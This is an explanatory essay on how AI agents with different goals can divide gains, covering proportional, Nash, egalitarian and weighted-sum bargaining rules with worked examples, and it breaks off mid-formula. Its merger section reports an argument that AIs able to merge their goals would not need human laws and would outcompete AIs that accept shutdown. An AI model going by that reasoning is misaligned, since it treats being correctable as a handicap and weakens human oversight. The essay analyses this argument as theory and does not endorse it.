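# How AI Agents with Different Goals Can Divide Gains by a Shared Standard of Comparison

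## The problem of dividing a gain between agents with different goals

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation without asking for approval at each step. Agents that serve different people usually have different goals, but they can still both do better by making a deal than by ignoring each other. There are usually many such deals, some better for one agent and some better for the other. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, is the study of how to choose among them. One family of rules gives the agents gains in a fixed ratio. Any such rule needs a standard of comparison, which sets how much of one agent's gain counts as equal to a given gain of another.

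Companies already face this problem in practice. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes firms that authorise agents to settle purchasing terms, including with suppliers that would not be worth negotiating with individually. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the AI developer ran among its own staff. Agents built on its Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs of the market, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another. Both agents accepted both prices over no sale. The price was higher when a stronger model did the selling, so bargaining skill rather than any principle determined how the gain was divided.

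### A shared budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a more complicated case, in which four simulated researchers have an agent each and the agents share one overnight budget of 100 million output tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce). The researchers' jobs need 288 million. Nadia wants 40 tests for a product launch review. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, each of which adds less than the one before. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and Rosa has a two-stage build that can wait until Friday. Any agent can cancel anyone's jobs.

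Across 25 scenarios of this type, with four to sixteen users, teams of agents that could message each other reached 30% of the best achievable value running on Claude Opus 5 and 12% on Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving all the users reached 64% on Opus 5 and 32% on Sonnet 5. Disagreement over shares explains at most part of this gap, because many agents in the larger teams never acted at all. Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of budget. With four or eight users, these teams beat the single agent. A lead can follow that instruction only if it has some way to compare the value of Nadia's tests with the value of Viktor's experiments.

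With only those two users and the paper's figures, each of Nadia's 40 tests needs 1.8 million tokens and each of Viktor's ten experiments needs 5.4 million. Together the jobs need 126 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. If neither agent cuts anything, all fifty jobs run side by side and the budget runs out with each job about four-fifths done and none finished. If the agents agree on what to drop, they can finish all 40 tests and five experiments, or give up three tests for each extra experiment, down to 25 tests and all ten experiments.

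This is a bargaining problem, which consists of the set of outcomes the agents could reach together (the feasible set) and the outcome if they fail to agree (the disagreement point). Here, the disagreement point is that neither side has any finished jobs. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) writes the feasible set for two agents as a set *F* of payoff pairs and the disagreement point as *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂). A bargaining solution is then a rule that picks one point from *F*.

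An outcome is efficient (economists call it Pareto-optimal) if no other feasible outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Finishing 30 tests and five experiments is feasible but not efficient, because the budget allows ten more tests without making Viktor worse off. Exactly six deals in this example are efficient. Efficiency rules out waste, but it doesn't determine which of the six deals to choose, which is the only thing the two agents disagree about.

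*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) uses a more demanding definition, under which the outcomes in dispute must also be equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning its part while the other keeps to its own. This matters in the token case because an agent can restart a job that it has cancelled, so a deal may not hold through the night. The simpler definition assumes that the agents will keep to whatever they agree.

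### Why equal gains mean nothing without units

Measuring a gain requires numbers, which a utility function provides. It assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and gambles with higher average numbers. An agent's gain from a deal is the utility of the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point.

To score their teams, Paliskara and colleagues assigned values to finished jobs. The agents never saw these values, which serve here as utilities. A test is worth 0.4 points, the first experiment 2.6, the second 2.0, and so on down to 0.15 for the tenth. They then multiplied each user's values by a priority weight, which the table leaves out. Both agents have zero utility when no jobs are finished, so each agent's gain equals its utility.

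| Tests finished (Nadia) | Experiments finished (Viktor) | Nadia's gain | Viktor's gain | Viktor's gain, times ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 16.0 | 8.15 | 81.5 |
| 37 | 6 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 88 |
| 34 | 7 | 13.6 | 9.3 | 93 |
| 31 | 8 | 12.4 | 9.65 | 96.5 |
| 28 | 9 | 11.2 | 9.85 | 98.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100 |

Now suppose we multiply all of Viktor's utilities by ten, as in the last column. His agent still prefers more experiments to fewer, and its attitude to risk stays the same. Offered either seven experiments for certain or a coin toss between five and ten, it still takes the seven, because 9.3 is more than the coin toss's average of 9.075 on the old scale, and 93 is more than 90.75 on the new one. No choice the agent could face would reveal which column it uses.

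Comparisons between the two agents do change. On the original scale, the deal in the bottom row, with 25 tests and all ten experiments, gives exactly equal gains. On the new scale, no efficient deal comes close to equal gains, and the nearest is in the top row. Making the gains as equal as possible would now move 15 tests to Nadia and take five experiments from Viktor, though neither agent's goals have changed.

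If *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *a*·*u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. The constant *b* shifts the zero point but doesn't affect gains, because a gain is a difference between two utilities. The factor *a* changes the unit, so it multiplies every gain by *a*. Theorists often set the disagreement point to zero for convenience, as Baumann notes, but this fixes only the zero point, not the unit. Some bargaining rules, such as the Nash solution, give the same answer whatever the units. But a rule that requires equal gains, or gains in a ratio of two to one, is undefined until the units are fixed.

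The values in the paper would not be enough to divide the budget. Paliskara and colleagues call the exact numbers "somewhat arbitrary" and defend only the priority order behind them. When they rescored their runs with 1,000 random sets of values in the same order, the number of scenarios in which the single agent beat the team hardly changed. That is good support for their comparison of single agents with teams. But while an order can place one of Viktor's experiments above one of Nadia's tests, the experiment displaces three tests, and whether it is worth more than all three depends on the exact numbers.

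### Four things that are easy to confuse

People who say that two agents "understand each other" or "are aligned with each other" may mean that the agents have the same goals, that each knows the other's goals, that they measure gains on a common scale, or that they accept the same rule for dividing gains. Agents can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, but people discussing cooperation between AI systems often confuse them.

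Agents with the same goals have nothing to divide. If Nadia's and Viktor's agents both cared only about the total number of finished jobs, both would choose the top row of the table, where the total is 45. They might still fail because of a miscommunication, but neither would have a reason to hold out. Stastny and colleagues call such cases pure coordination problems. Current agents do comparatively well when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting peers with their own goals.

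Language models are fairly good at working out the other side's goals, but this is a separate skill from negotiating a good deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about what their partner wanted. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, yet the informed side did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the actual preferences did. Agents often know less about what their own side wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market for second-hand books, an agent that had chatted with its user for five minutes ranked pairs of books as the user did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So for a deployed agent, the theory's utility function is an estimate of what its user wants.

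Better estimates would still not produce a common scale. Even if each agent knew all of the other's preferences, including those over gambles, it would know the other's utility function only up to the choice of zero point and unit, and a common scale requires fixing the unit. Viktor's two columns describe the same preferences, so the agents cannot learn which one to set beside Nadia's by being honest or by inspecting each other's goals.

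A common scale also doesn't settle which rule to use for dividing the gain. Suppose both agents accept the paper's original values. Nadia's agent might still propose the deal with the largest total gain (the top row, with 24.15 points), while Viktor's might propose the deal with equal gains (the bottom row). Agents can also agree on equal gains as the rule but disagree about what it requires because each uses its own units.

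Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for conflicts in which agents follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that all of them prefer to no deal. In their example, two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, and the payoffs are asymmetric. Maximising the sum of payoffs selects Bach, doing the best for whoever is worse off selects Stravinsky, and maximising the product selects a coin toss. If the payoffs are symmetric, so that for every outcome paying (*a*, *b*) another pays (*b*, *a*), the conflict disappears, because any impartial principle then recommends a fair coin toss. But this solution already assumes a scale for the payoffs, since multiplying one player's payoffs by ten would make the game asymmetric.

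Baumann points out that even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent, one side may regard a division as fair while the other regards it as exploitation.

### What separate training means

Separately trained agents come from different training runs, usually at different developers, and did not learn by interacting with each other. Stastny and colleagues have in mind a situation where two companies each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without consulting the other.

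Agents trained together adapt to each other. If one holds out for a share that the other refuses, both lose reward, and further training can push them towards a division that both accept, whether or not anyone can justify it. Separately trained agents have had no chance to adapt to each other in this way, and a conflict between the habits they formed elsewhere may appear only when they negotiate a real deal.

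*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, a protocol that lets agents working for competing parties exchange messages and delegate tasks. The protocol carries offers but doesn't specify which offers are sound, and the paper warns that whatever the agents happen to do may become standard practice. Discussing the rule for dividing the gain first doesn't obviously help either, because the agents can bargain over the rule too. Nadia's agent does better under a rule that favours the largest total, while Viktor's does better under one that favours equality, and both can see this in advance.

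A developer can write a rule for its own models. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays from the Financial Times that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with agents whose goals conflict with theirs. It also describes how some of the more cooperative agents in the book market accepted books lower on their users' lists so that every agent could get one. This looks like a considerate rule for sharing, but every agent in that market was a Claude, and nothing guarantees the same restraint from an agent that another company trained to win.

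Most of the available evidence covers agents that serve different users but have a common origin. The agents in Project Deal were all Claude models, and Paliskara and colleagues report their results model by model, with no figures for teams that mix developers. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to agents from different developers, partly because those agents may have learned from much of the same text and so may not be entirely unrelated.

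To pick a row of the table by comparing gains, Nadia's and Viktor's agents need a rule that turns a comparison into a deal. They also need a source for the comparison. It cannot be derived from their preferences, so it would have to come from a formula, a convention or something in their training. It is not yet clear how much of the problem would go away if both agents came from the same developer, or shared data or even weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves).

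## How the proportional rule works

The proportional rule turns a comparison into a deal by starting at the disagreement point and raising every agent's gain together, in a fixed ratio, until the feasible set allows no more. It needs the feasible set, written here as *S*, the disagreement point *d*, and the comparison weights *w*, one positive number per agent. The outcome is

*d* + *t*·*w*, with *t* as large as *S* allows.

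Kalai (1977) introduced the family of proportional rules in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. In the form Rachmilevitch (2012) uses in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, one of two agents gains *t*·*w*₁ and the other gains *t*·*w*₂, so the ratio of their gains is *w*₁ to *w*₂ in every problem. Doubling the weights from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 halves *t*, so the outcome stays the same. Equal weights give the egalitarian solution.

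When the terms of a deal can't be adjusted smoothly, there may be no efficient deal with exactly the right ratio of gains. The agents can then divide each gain by its weight and choose the deal in which the smaller result is largest. (The formula leads to the same deal if agents can throw away surplus utility, as much of the theory assumes.) For the shared token budget, with a weight of 3 for Nadia and 2 for Viktor, the rule selects 34 tests and seven experiments, which gives them gains of 13.6 and 9.3. Divided by the weights, the results are 4.53 and 4.65. In every other efficient deal, the smaller result is 4.4 or less.

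### The Meeting Game

Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* reproduces an example from the game theorist Ken Binmore that shows how the proportional rule differs from its main rivals. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten locations. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Each person's gain from meeting at a location is their payoff there minus what they would get if they failed to meet.

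| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4 | 34 | 30 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 | 36 | 68 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12 | 32 | 44 | 384 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 450 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 46 | 504 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |
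| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 240 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42 | −2 | 40 | – |

Adam would rather stay at home than go to location 1, and Eve would rather stay at home than go to location 10, so neither location is a plausible deal.

The egalitarian rule selects location 6, where both gain 24. The Nash rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the gains and selects location 7. Ślepowroński, following Binmore, describes this as roughly the deal that two rational players with equal bargaining power would strike if neither appealed to fairness. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of payoffs and selects location 8. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that this rule ignores the disagreement point, so in some problems it leaves an agent worse off than with no deal.

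The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes each agent's gain proportional to its ideal gain, the most it could gain from any deal that leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. Adam's ideal gain is 40, at location 9, and Eve's is 34, at location 2. No location gives gains in exactly that 40:34 ratio. The best is location 6, where Adam gets 60% of his ideal gain and Eve gets 71% of hers. At location 7, Eve would get only 59%.

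With weights of 3 for Adam and 2 for Eve, the proportional rule selects location 7, where Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20. The Nash rule also selects location 7, but only because of the shape of this game. The two rules can select different outcomes in other games, or when the units change.

Suppose we double all of Eve's payoffs, including her payoff from not meeting. As with Viktor's utilities earlier, her preferences stay the same.

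| Rule | Original units | Eve's units doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 6 | 8 |
| Proportional, weights 3:2 | 7 | 8 |
| Nash | 7 | 7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6 | 6 |
| Utilitarian | 8 | 3 |

The egalitarian rule now chooses location 8, where Adam gains 36 and Eve gains 32, because this is the closest it can get to gains that are both high and equal. On her original scale, Eve's gain has fallen from 24 to 16. The Nash choice stays at 7 because doubling Eve's numbers doubles every product, so the same location still has the largest one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice stays at 6 because Eve's ideal gain doubles along with her other gains.

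The utilitarian choice shifts far in the opposite direction. Ślepowroński notes that a player whose payoffs are multiplied by a large number does well under the utilitarian rule and badly under the egalitarian one. If Eve is that player, giving her more of what she wants adds more to the sum, but she also needs less of it to match the other player's gain.

The Nash choice lies between the egalitarian and utilitarian choices on both scales. Rachmilevitch traces this to a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley, which implies that the Nash outcome always lies between the other two.

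### Kalai's theorem

The proportional rule's dependence on units looks like a defect. Kalai's theorem gives a reason to put up with it, by showing that proportional rules are the only ones that meet a short list of conditions. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states a tightened version of the theorem and credits the improvement to Alvin Roth. It sets the disagreement point to zero and assumes that agents can agree on lotteries and can throw utility away. A rule is then proportional if and only if it meets these five conditions:

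- Homogeneity: if every feasible gain doubles for both agents, the chosen gains double too.
- Strong individual rationality: no agent ends up below the disagreement point, and every agent gains something whenever there is a deal that benefits them all.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.
- Individual monotonicity: if the feasible set grows, but the most that Eve could get with Adam gaining nothing stays the same, Adam does not lose. The same holds with the names swapped.
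- Continuity: a slight change in the feasible set changes the outcome only slightly.

Homogeneity is much weaker than independence of units. It covers a change that multiplies both agents' gains by the same number, but not one that doubles Eve's gains alone.

The dispute centers on two conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity. According to Kıbrıs, the Nash rule satisfies the first but violates the second, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does the reverse. Only a proportional rule can satisfy both along with the milder conditions.

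*On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) reports a long-standing objection by Luce and Raiffa to independence of irrelevant alternatives. The removed options may all have been good for the same agent, and a fair rule might then adjust the choice.

A simpler version of the theorem uses a stronger form of monotonicity, under which nobody loses when more options become available. The Nash rule can violate this condition. If Adam and Eve can agree on lotteries, they can reach any average of two locations' payoffs. The efficient outcomes between locations 3 and 8 then form a straight line, on which Eve gains 40 − 2*x*/3 if Adam gains *x*. The Nash rule still selects location 7.

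Suppose an eleventh location opens, with gains of 60 for Adam and 12 for Eve. The Nash outcome moves to a lottery between locations 3 and 11 in which Adam gains 44.4 and Eve 18.5. Eve loses 1.5 points even though every old option is still available, so she would be better off preventing the new location from opening. With weights of 3 and 2, the proportional outcome moves from (30, 20) to about (34.2, 22.8), and both benefit.

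Kıbrıs proves that only the egalitarian rule meets this stronger monotonicity condition together with three others. Weak efficiency means no feasible outcome is better for everyone than the chosen one. Symmetry means that if swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged, their gains are equal. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities adds the same constant to its utility from the chosen outcome and changes nothing else.

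The proof starts with the egalitarian outcome, here (24, 24), and temporarily removes every option in which Adam or Eve gains more than 24. The remaining options form a square, which is symmetric, so symmetry and weak efficiency lead to its corner, (24, 24). By monotonicity, restoring the other options cannot reduce either side's gain below 24. Since (24, 24) is efficient, neither side can gain more than 24 without the other gaining less, so the outcome stays at (24, 24).

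The proportional rule can be inefficient. Suppose a deal can raise Adam's gain to 30 or more, but nothing can raise Eve's above 10. With equal weights, the rule stops at (10, 10), even though Adam could gain more without reducing Eve's gain. Rachmilevitch's *Gradual Negotiations* discusses an extension that gives such an agent the extra gain, but it violates continuity. The problem does not arise when agents can always trade a little of one side's gain for some of the other's, as they can along the whole efficient edge of the Meeting Game with lotteries.

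### Bargaining in stages

Kalai also proposed a condition called step-by-step negotiations. Suppose one bargaining problem lies inside a larger one and both have the same disagreement point. The agents could settle the larger problem directly, or they could settle the smaller one first and use the result as the disagreement point for the larger one. The condition requires both routes to lead to the same outcome.

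Suppose Adam and Eve first settle a small problem in which they can divide ten points of gain however they like. With weights of 3 and 2, they agree on gains of 6 and 4. They could produce these gains with a lottery that has a 20% chance of sending them to location 7 and otherwise leaves them apart. The rule then adds gains in the same ratio until it reaches the efficient line. Eight steps of (3, 2) bring them to (30, 20), the same result they would have reached without settling the small problem first.

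Under the Nash rule, Adam and Eve divide the ten points equally, because 5 × 5 is the largest product available. This makes (5, 5) the new disagreement point, so the rule now maximises (*x* − 5)(35 − 2*x*/3), where *x* is Adam's total gain. At the maximum, Adam gains 28.75 and Eve gains about 20.83. Without the first round they would have reached (30, 20), so Adam loses 1.25 points from it and Eve gains 0.83. Eve therefore has a reason to insist on the first round and Adam has a reason to refuse it, so they now have to bargain about the agenda as well as the location. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same problem on a smaller scale. With lotteries, the outcome is about (26.9, 22.1) without the first round and about (26.5, 22.3) with it.

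These numbers show that a proportional rule passes the test. The following example shows why no other kind of rule does. Suppose a rule divides one point of gain into 0.6 for Adam and 0.4 for Eve, and they have two points to divide. If they divide one point first, they reach (0.6, 0.4) and have one point left. Under translation invariance, their new starting position doesn't affect how they divide it, so they again add 0.6 and 0.4 and finish at (1.2, 0.8). Dividing in stages cannot change the result, so dividing both points at once must also give (1.2, 0.8). The same reasoning gives (6, 4) for ten points and (0.3, 0.2) for half a point, and it extends to amounts of any size.

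The argument so far covers only problems in which the agents can transfer gains one for one. Now suppose Adam can gain at most 6 and Eve at most 4, and every outcome within those limits is feasible. This box of outcomes lies inside the ten-point problem, which the rule settles at (6, 4). If the rule gave (6, 3) in the box, Adam and Eve would have one more point to divide when they moved on to the ten-point problem. Strong individual rationality requires both to gain from that point, so Adam would finish above 6, which contradicts the (6, 4) result. An outcome such as (5, 3) fails because both could still gain within the box, so settling the same box again would change the result. The rule must therefore choose the corner, (6, 4), and the same holds for every box whose corner is in the ratio 3:2.

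Any other feasible set contains boxes of this kind. In the Meeting Game with lotteries, the box with its corner at (29.7, 19.8) fits inside the efficient line. If Adam and Eve first agree on an outcome within that box, they reach its corner, and neither can lose in the next stage. Larger boxes bring them as close to (30, 20) as we like, and neither can gain from there without the other losing, so the outcome must be (30, 20). The same reasoning applies to other feasible sets, so a rule that divides one point 6 to 4 must give gains in the ratio 3:2 everywhere.

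This argument, which follows the proof in *Gradual Negotiations*, depends heavily on translation invariance. Without it, the ratio could vary with where the agents start. Rachmilevitch describes a rule that meets all the conditions of his theorem except translation invariance. It divides gains equally when the agents' disagreement payoffs are close together and otherwise gives twice as much to the agent with the better fallback. Some people would find this rule more realistic than a constant ratio, since strong parties often get more.

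Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, reaches a weaker conclusion from a related condition on sequences of problems. His four conditions imply that a rule equalises gains on some pair of scales, but these scales may stretch one part of an agent's range more than another, so the ratio of gains on the original scales could change as the gains grow. Consistency between stages therefore supports some common standard quite generally, but a constant ratio also requires assuming that starting points make no difference.

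Staging is useful when agents do not yet know what they will be able to do. Nadia's and Viktor's agents might start the night without knowing whether more tokens will become available, and they may want a partial deal in case their negotiation breaks down before they find out. Rachmilevitch bases his own theorem on this situation, using a condition he calls interim improvement. It requires that whenever the feasible set could be either of two sets, one containing the other, there is an interim deal that benefits everyone and leaves the final outcome unchanged in both cases. He proves that only proportional rules satisfy this condition together with individual rationality, translation invariance and continuity.

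The eleventh location shows how the Nash rule fails. An interim deal leaves the Nash outcome unchanged if it lies on the straight line between the disagreement point and that outcome. The interim gains must be in the ratio 3:2 if the new location stays closed and 2.4:1 if it opens. No deal can have both ratios, so any interim deal favours one side in at least one case, and the agents have a reason to fight over it. Under the proportional rule with weights of 3 and 2, the (6, 4) deal leaves the final outcome unchanged whether or not the location opens.

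The agents could instead sign a contract that specifies a different outcome for each case. Rachmilevitch replies that such contracts can be complicated and costly, and that they don't protect the agents if talks collapse before the uncertainty resolves. But his interim deal has to be binding, because an agent that can restart the jobs it agreed to cancel, as in the token example, has not moved the disagreement point.

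Kalai also concedes a more general weakness, which is that the conditions about stages apply to any two problems with the right payoffs, even if the underlying situations are unrelated. Someone could accept that staging should not affect a particular negotiation about tokens without accepting that the same ratio must apply to an unrelated negotiation about delivery dates. Kalai's argument has much less force for two agents that will meet only once and settle everything in one round than for agents with a long series of overlapping deals.

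### Whether a rule can depend on units

The main objection to the proportional rule is that its outcome depends on the units chosen for each agent's utility. If utilities only represent preferences, those units are a choice of notation and carry no information about the agents. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks why anyone would want to equate "meaningless numbers".

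Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff between 0 and 1. The Union prefers a low tariff and the candidate a high one. If the payoffs are 1 − *t* for the Union and *t* for the candidate, where *t* is the tariff, the Nash and egalitarian rules both set the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoffs leaves the Nash tariff at 1/2 but raises the egalitarian tariff to 2/3.

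The reply is that utility numbers can represent more than preferences. In Rachmilevitch's example, people divide a resource that they value in money, so their utilities measure willingness to pay in the same unit for everyone. Doubling one person's numbers would mean that this person is willing to pay twice as much, a real change that could reasonably affect the outcome. Kıbrıs makes a similar point about the tariff. The egalitarian rule assumes that payoffs are comparable, so it treats the two versions of the negotiation as different, and the Union's payoffs in the second version represent larger gains.

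If the doubling is only a change of notation, the agents have to change the weights as well. Suppose Adam and Eve accept equal weights on the original scales. When Eve's numbers double, her weight must double too, which changes the ratio from 1:1 to 1:2. The rule then still selects location 6, with gains of 24 and 48 on the new scales. Keeping the weights at 1:1 would mean adopting a different standard of comparison. Similarly, a speed limit of 60 is meaningless without a unit, and changing the unit without converting the number changes the limit.

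So the objection succeeds only against a proportional rule with no stated standard. The Nash rule is independent of units, but Kalai (2007) observes in *Games in Coalitional Form* that Nash's condition on units excludes any method that uses information from outside the bargaining problem, even a method that a change of scale would not affect. If Adam and Eve both know that Eve cares far more about where they meet, the Nash rule cannot use that knowledge.

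The reply does not show that a suitable standard exists in any particular case. Money works as a standard for people who have similar amounts of it and want it for similar reasons. Two AI agents with different goals may have no comparable standard, and the one in the examples above is simply an assumption.

Who sets the units also matters in practice. If Eve could choose her own scale, she would have a reason to make her numbers small. Halving her payoffs moves the egalitarian choice from location 6 to location 4, where the reported gains are 15 each. On her original scale, her gain rises from 24 to 30. An agent could do this without misreporting any of its preferences, so the standard has to come from something other than each agent's own report.

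The Nash rule does not depend on the units in which each side reports its utility, so neither side can gain by changing them. But any rule that relies on reported preferences leaves some opportunity for manipulation. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, each side can misstate its attitude to risk. If the candidate country appears more averse to risk, the Nash tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is worse for the candidate. Each side therefore does better by appearing indifferent to risk, whatever its real attitude.

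### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai's theorem shows that the ratio of gains must be constant, but it does not determine the ratio. Weights of 1:1, 3:2 and 1,000:1 all meet the five conditions. With lotteries, weights of 1,000:1 would give Adam about 41.5 points in the Meeting Game and Eve about 0.04. Strong individual rationality requires only that Eve gain something, however little. In Kıbrıs's version of the theorem, symmetry selects equal gains, but only on scales that the agents have already chosen. Doubling Eve's payoffs would change which problems are symmetric and produce a different real division.

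Later theorems have mostly changed the conditions rather than filled this gap. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend the approach to larger groups in which some members can make deals without the rest. They again rely on monotonicity and define equal compensation in utilities that are already comparable between people. Carvalho shows that continuity follows from the other four conditions if agents can always trade some of one side's gain for some of the other's. Rachmilevitch (2021), in *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, weakens Kalai's condition on stages but assumes continuity. Bossert and Peters (2022), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, derive the same family of rules from a condition on how the outcome responds to changes in the disagreement point. Because different sets of conditions lead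 to proportional rules, it is harder to dismiss the rules as a product of one questionable condition, but the weights are still an input.

Kalai recognised that finding the right proportions is "a more difficult problem", a remark quoted in *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove et al., 2017). Binmore thinks that people inherit them from their culture, and other theorists have proposed formulas that fix each agent's unit. Saglam suggests calculating the proportions from the asymmetries in the bargaining problem, so that agents would not need to already have a standard. But the proportions would then change from one problem to the next, and by Kalai's theorem a rule without a fixed ratio must violate at least one of his conditions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also calculates its proportions from the problem, using each agent's ideal gain, which is why a preliminary round over ten points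 was enough to change its outcome.

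## Merging goals compared with agreeing on a ratio

Agents that cannot agree on a ratio might try to avoid dividing the gain by replacing themselves with a single agent that wants a mixture of what each of them wants. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that AIs will probably be able to do this, by combining their utility functions or by jointly building a successor, and that they will then cooperate much more efficiently than people do. A large company loses a great deal to shirking, office politics and the effort of watching for both, because its members keep their own goals. A merged agent has only one goal, so none of its parts gains by cheating another.

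Dai concluded that AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people should not count on AIs preserving human laws for that purpose. Dai also concluded that AIs that cannot merge may lose out to those that can. This is a problem for AI safety, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it, and guarantees the same for its successors, could hardly merge with one that doesn't.

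### The steps of a merger

Both agents would first reveal their goals, then trade proposals for their successor's goal until they agreed, including on how much priority it gives each agent's utility. They would build the successor at a site that both could watch, check that it followed the agreed design, transfer their resources to it and shut down. Neither agent would have to prove that it is trustworthy, because they would inspect the new machine rather than each other.

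The first and last steps look the most dangerous. In the first, an agent reveals its goals and plans, and the other side can use what it learns if the talks fail. *Agenda*, a research proposal on trade between developers and partly misaligned AIs, describes the same problem and suggests that each side send a trusted delegate into a secure "negotiation box". In the last step, the handover, whichever agent transfers its resources first is exposed. Moving them a little at a time limits the loss, but some assets, such as a permit or a duty owed to a third party, cannot be transferred in parts.

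Developers could also choose between merging and making deals before they deploy anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes how they could build either separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid costly conflict or one joint system. It argues that developers cannot safely leave this problem to the AIs.

### Choosing the priorities is the bargain

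A merged utility is usually a weighted sum, and the economist John Harsanyi gave the standard argument for that form. By his aggregation theorem, if a group's preferences over gambles are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, and depend only on the members' own preferences, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Maximising the product of gains, for example, violates the consistency condition. Gains of (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a product of zero, but a coin toss between them has average gains of (5, 5) and a product of 25, so the group would prefer the toss to either of its possible results. The theorem does not determine the weights in the sum. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, points out that they express how to rescale the members' utilities to make them comparable.

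Two agents that agree to maximise a weighted sum have not yet agreed on who gets what. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, makes the proportional rule and the weighted sum easy to compare by writing both with the same comparison weights. Both rules divide each agent's gain by its weight. The proportional rule then makes the results equal, while the weighted-sum rule picks the outcome where they add up to the largest total. An agent with a weight of 3 therefore has its utility multiplied by 1/3 in the sum. The two rules lead to the following outcomes in the Meeting Game.

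| Comparison weights, Adam to Eve | Proportional rule | Merged utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Location 6, gains 24 and 24 | Location 8, gains 36 and 16 |
| 3:2 | Location 7, gains 30 and 20 | Any location from 3 to 8 |
| 2:1 | Location 8, gains 36 and 16 | Location 3, gains 12 and 32 |

Raising Adam's weight helps him under the proportional rule but hurts him under the merged utility. Binmore (2007) also notes this reversal in *The Origins of Fair Play*. Halving an agent's weight has the same effect as doubling its payoffs, so the choices in the bottom row match those that resulted from doubling Eve's units.

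In the middle row, weights of 3:2 mean that three points for Adam count as much as two for Eve. Between locations 3 and 8, Eve loses two points for every three Adam gains, so the weighted sum is the same at all six locations. The successor is therefore indifferent among them, even though Eve's gain is 32 at one end and 16 at the other. If the ratio changes slightly in either direction, the successor chooses one of the ends. No weights would make it prefer location 7 to all the others.

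Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the straight edge becomes a curve with a single best point. The sum also ignores the disagreement point, so if Adam's utility has five times the priority of Eve's, the successor chooses location 10, which is worse for Eve than no deal. Agents that foresee this will judge any proposed priorities by the outcomes they lead to. They are then arguing over the same efficient deals as before, with a less precise way to choose among them.

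### When the agents expect different things

Critch shows that Harsanyi's formula, which works when the parties have the same beliefs, fails when their beliefs differ. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

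Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed priorities cannot carry out this plan. If their priorities are equal, it always splits the cake. If one person's priority is more than twice the other's, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

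An efficient robot has to do two things. It judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each party's priority by the probability that the party gave to what the robot has observed. At each step it maximises

*p*₁·*P*₁·*E*₁ + *p*₂·*P*₂·*E*₂,

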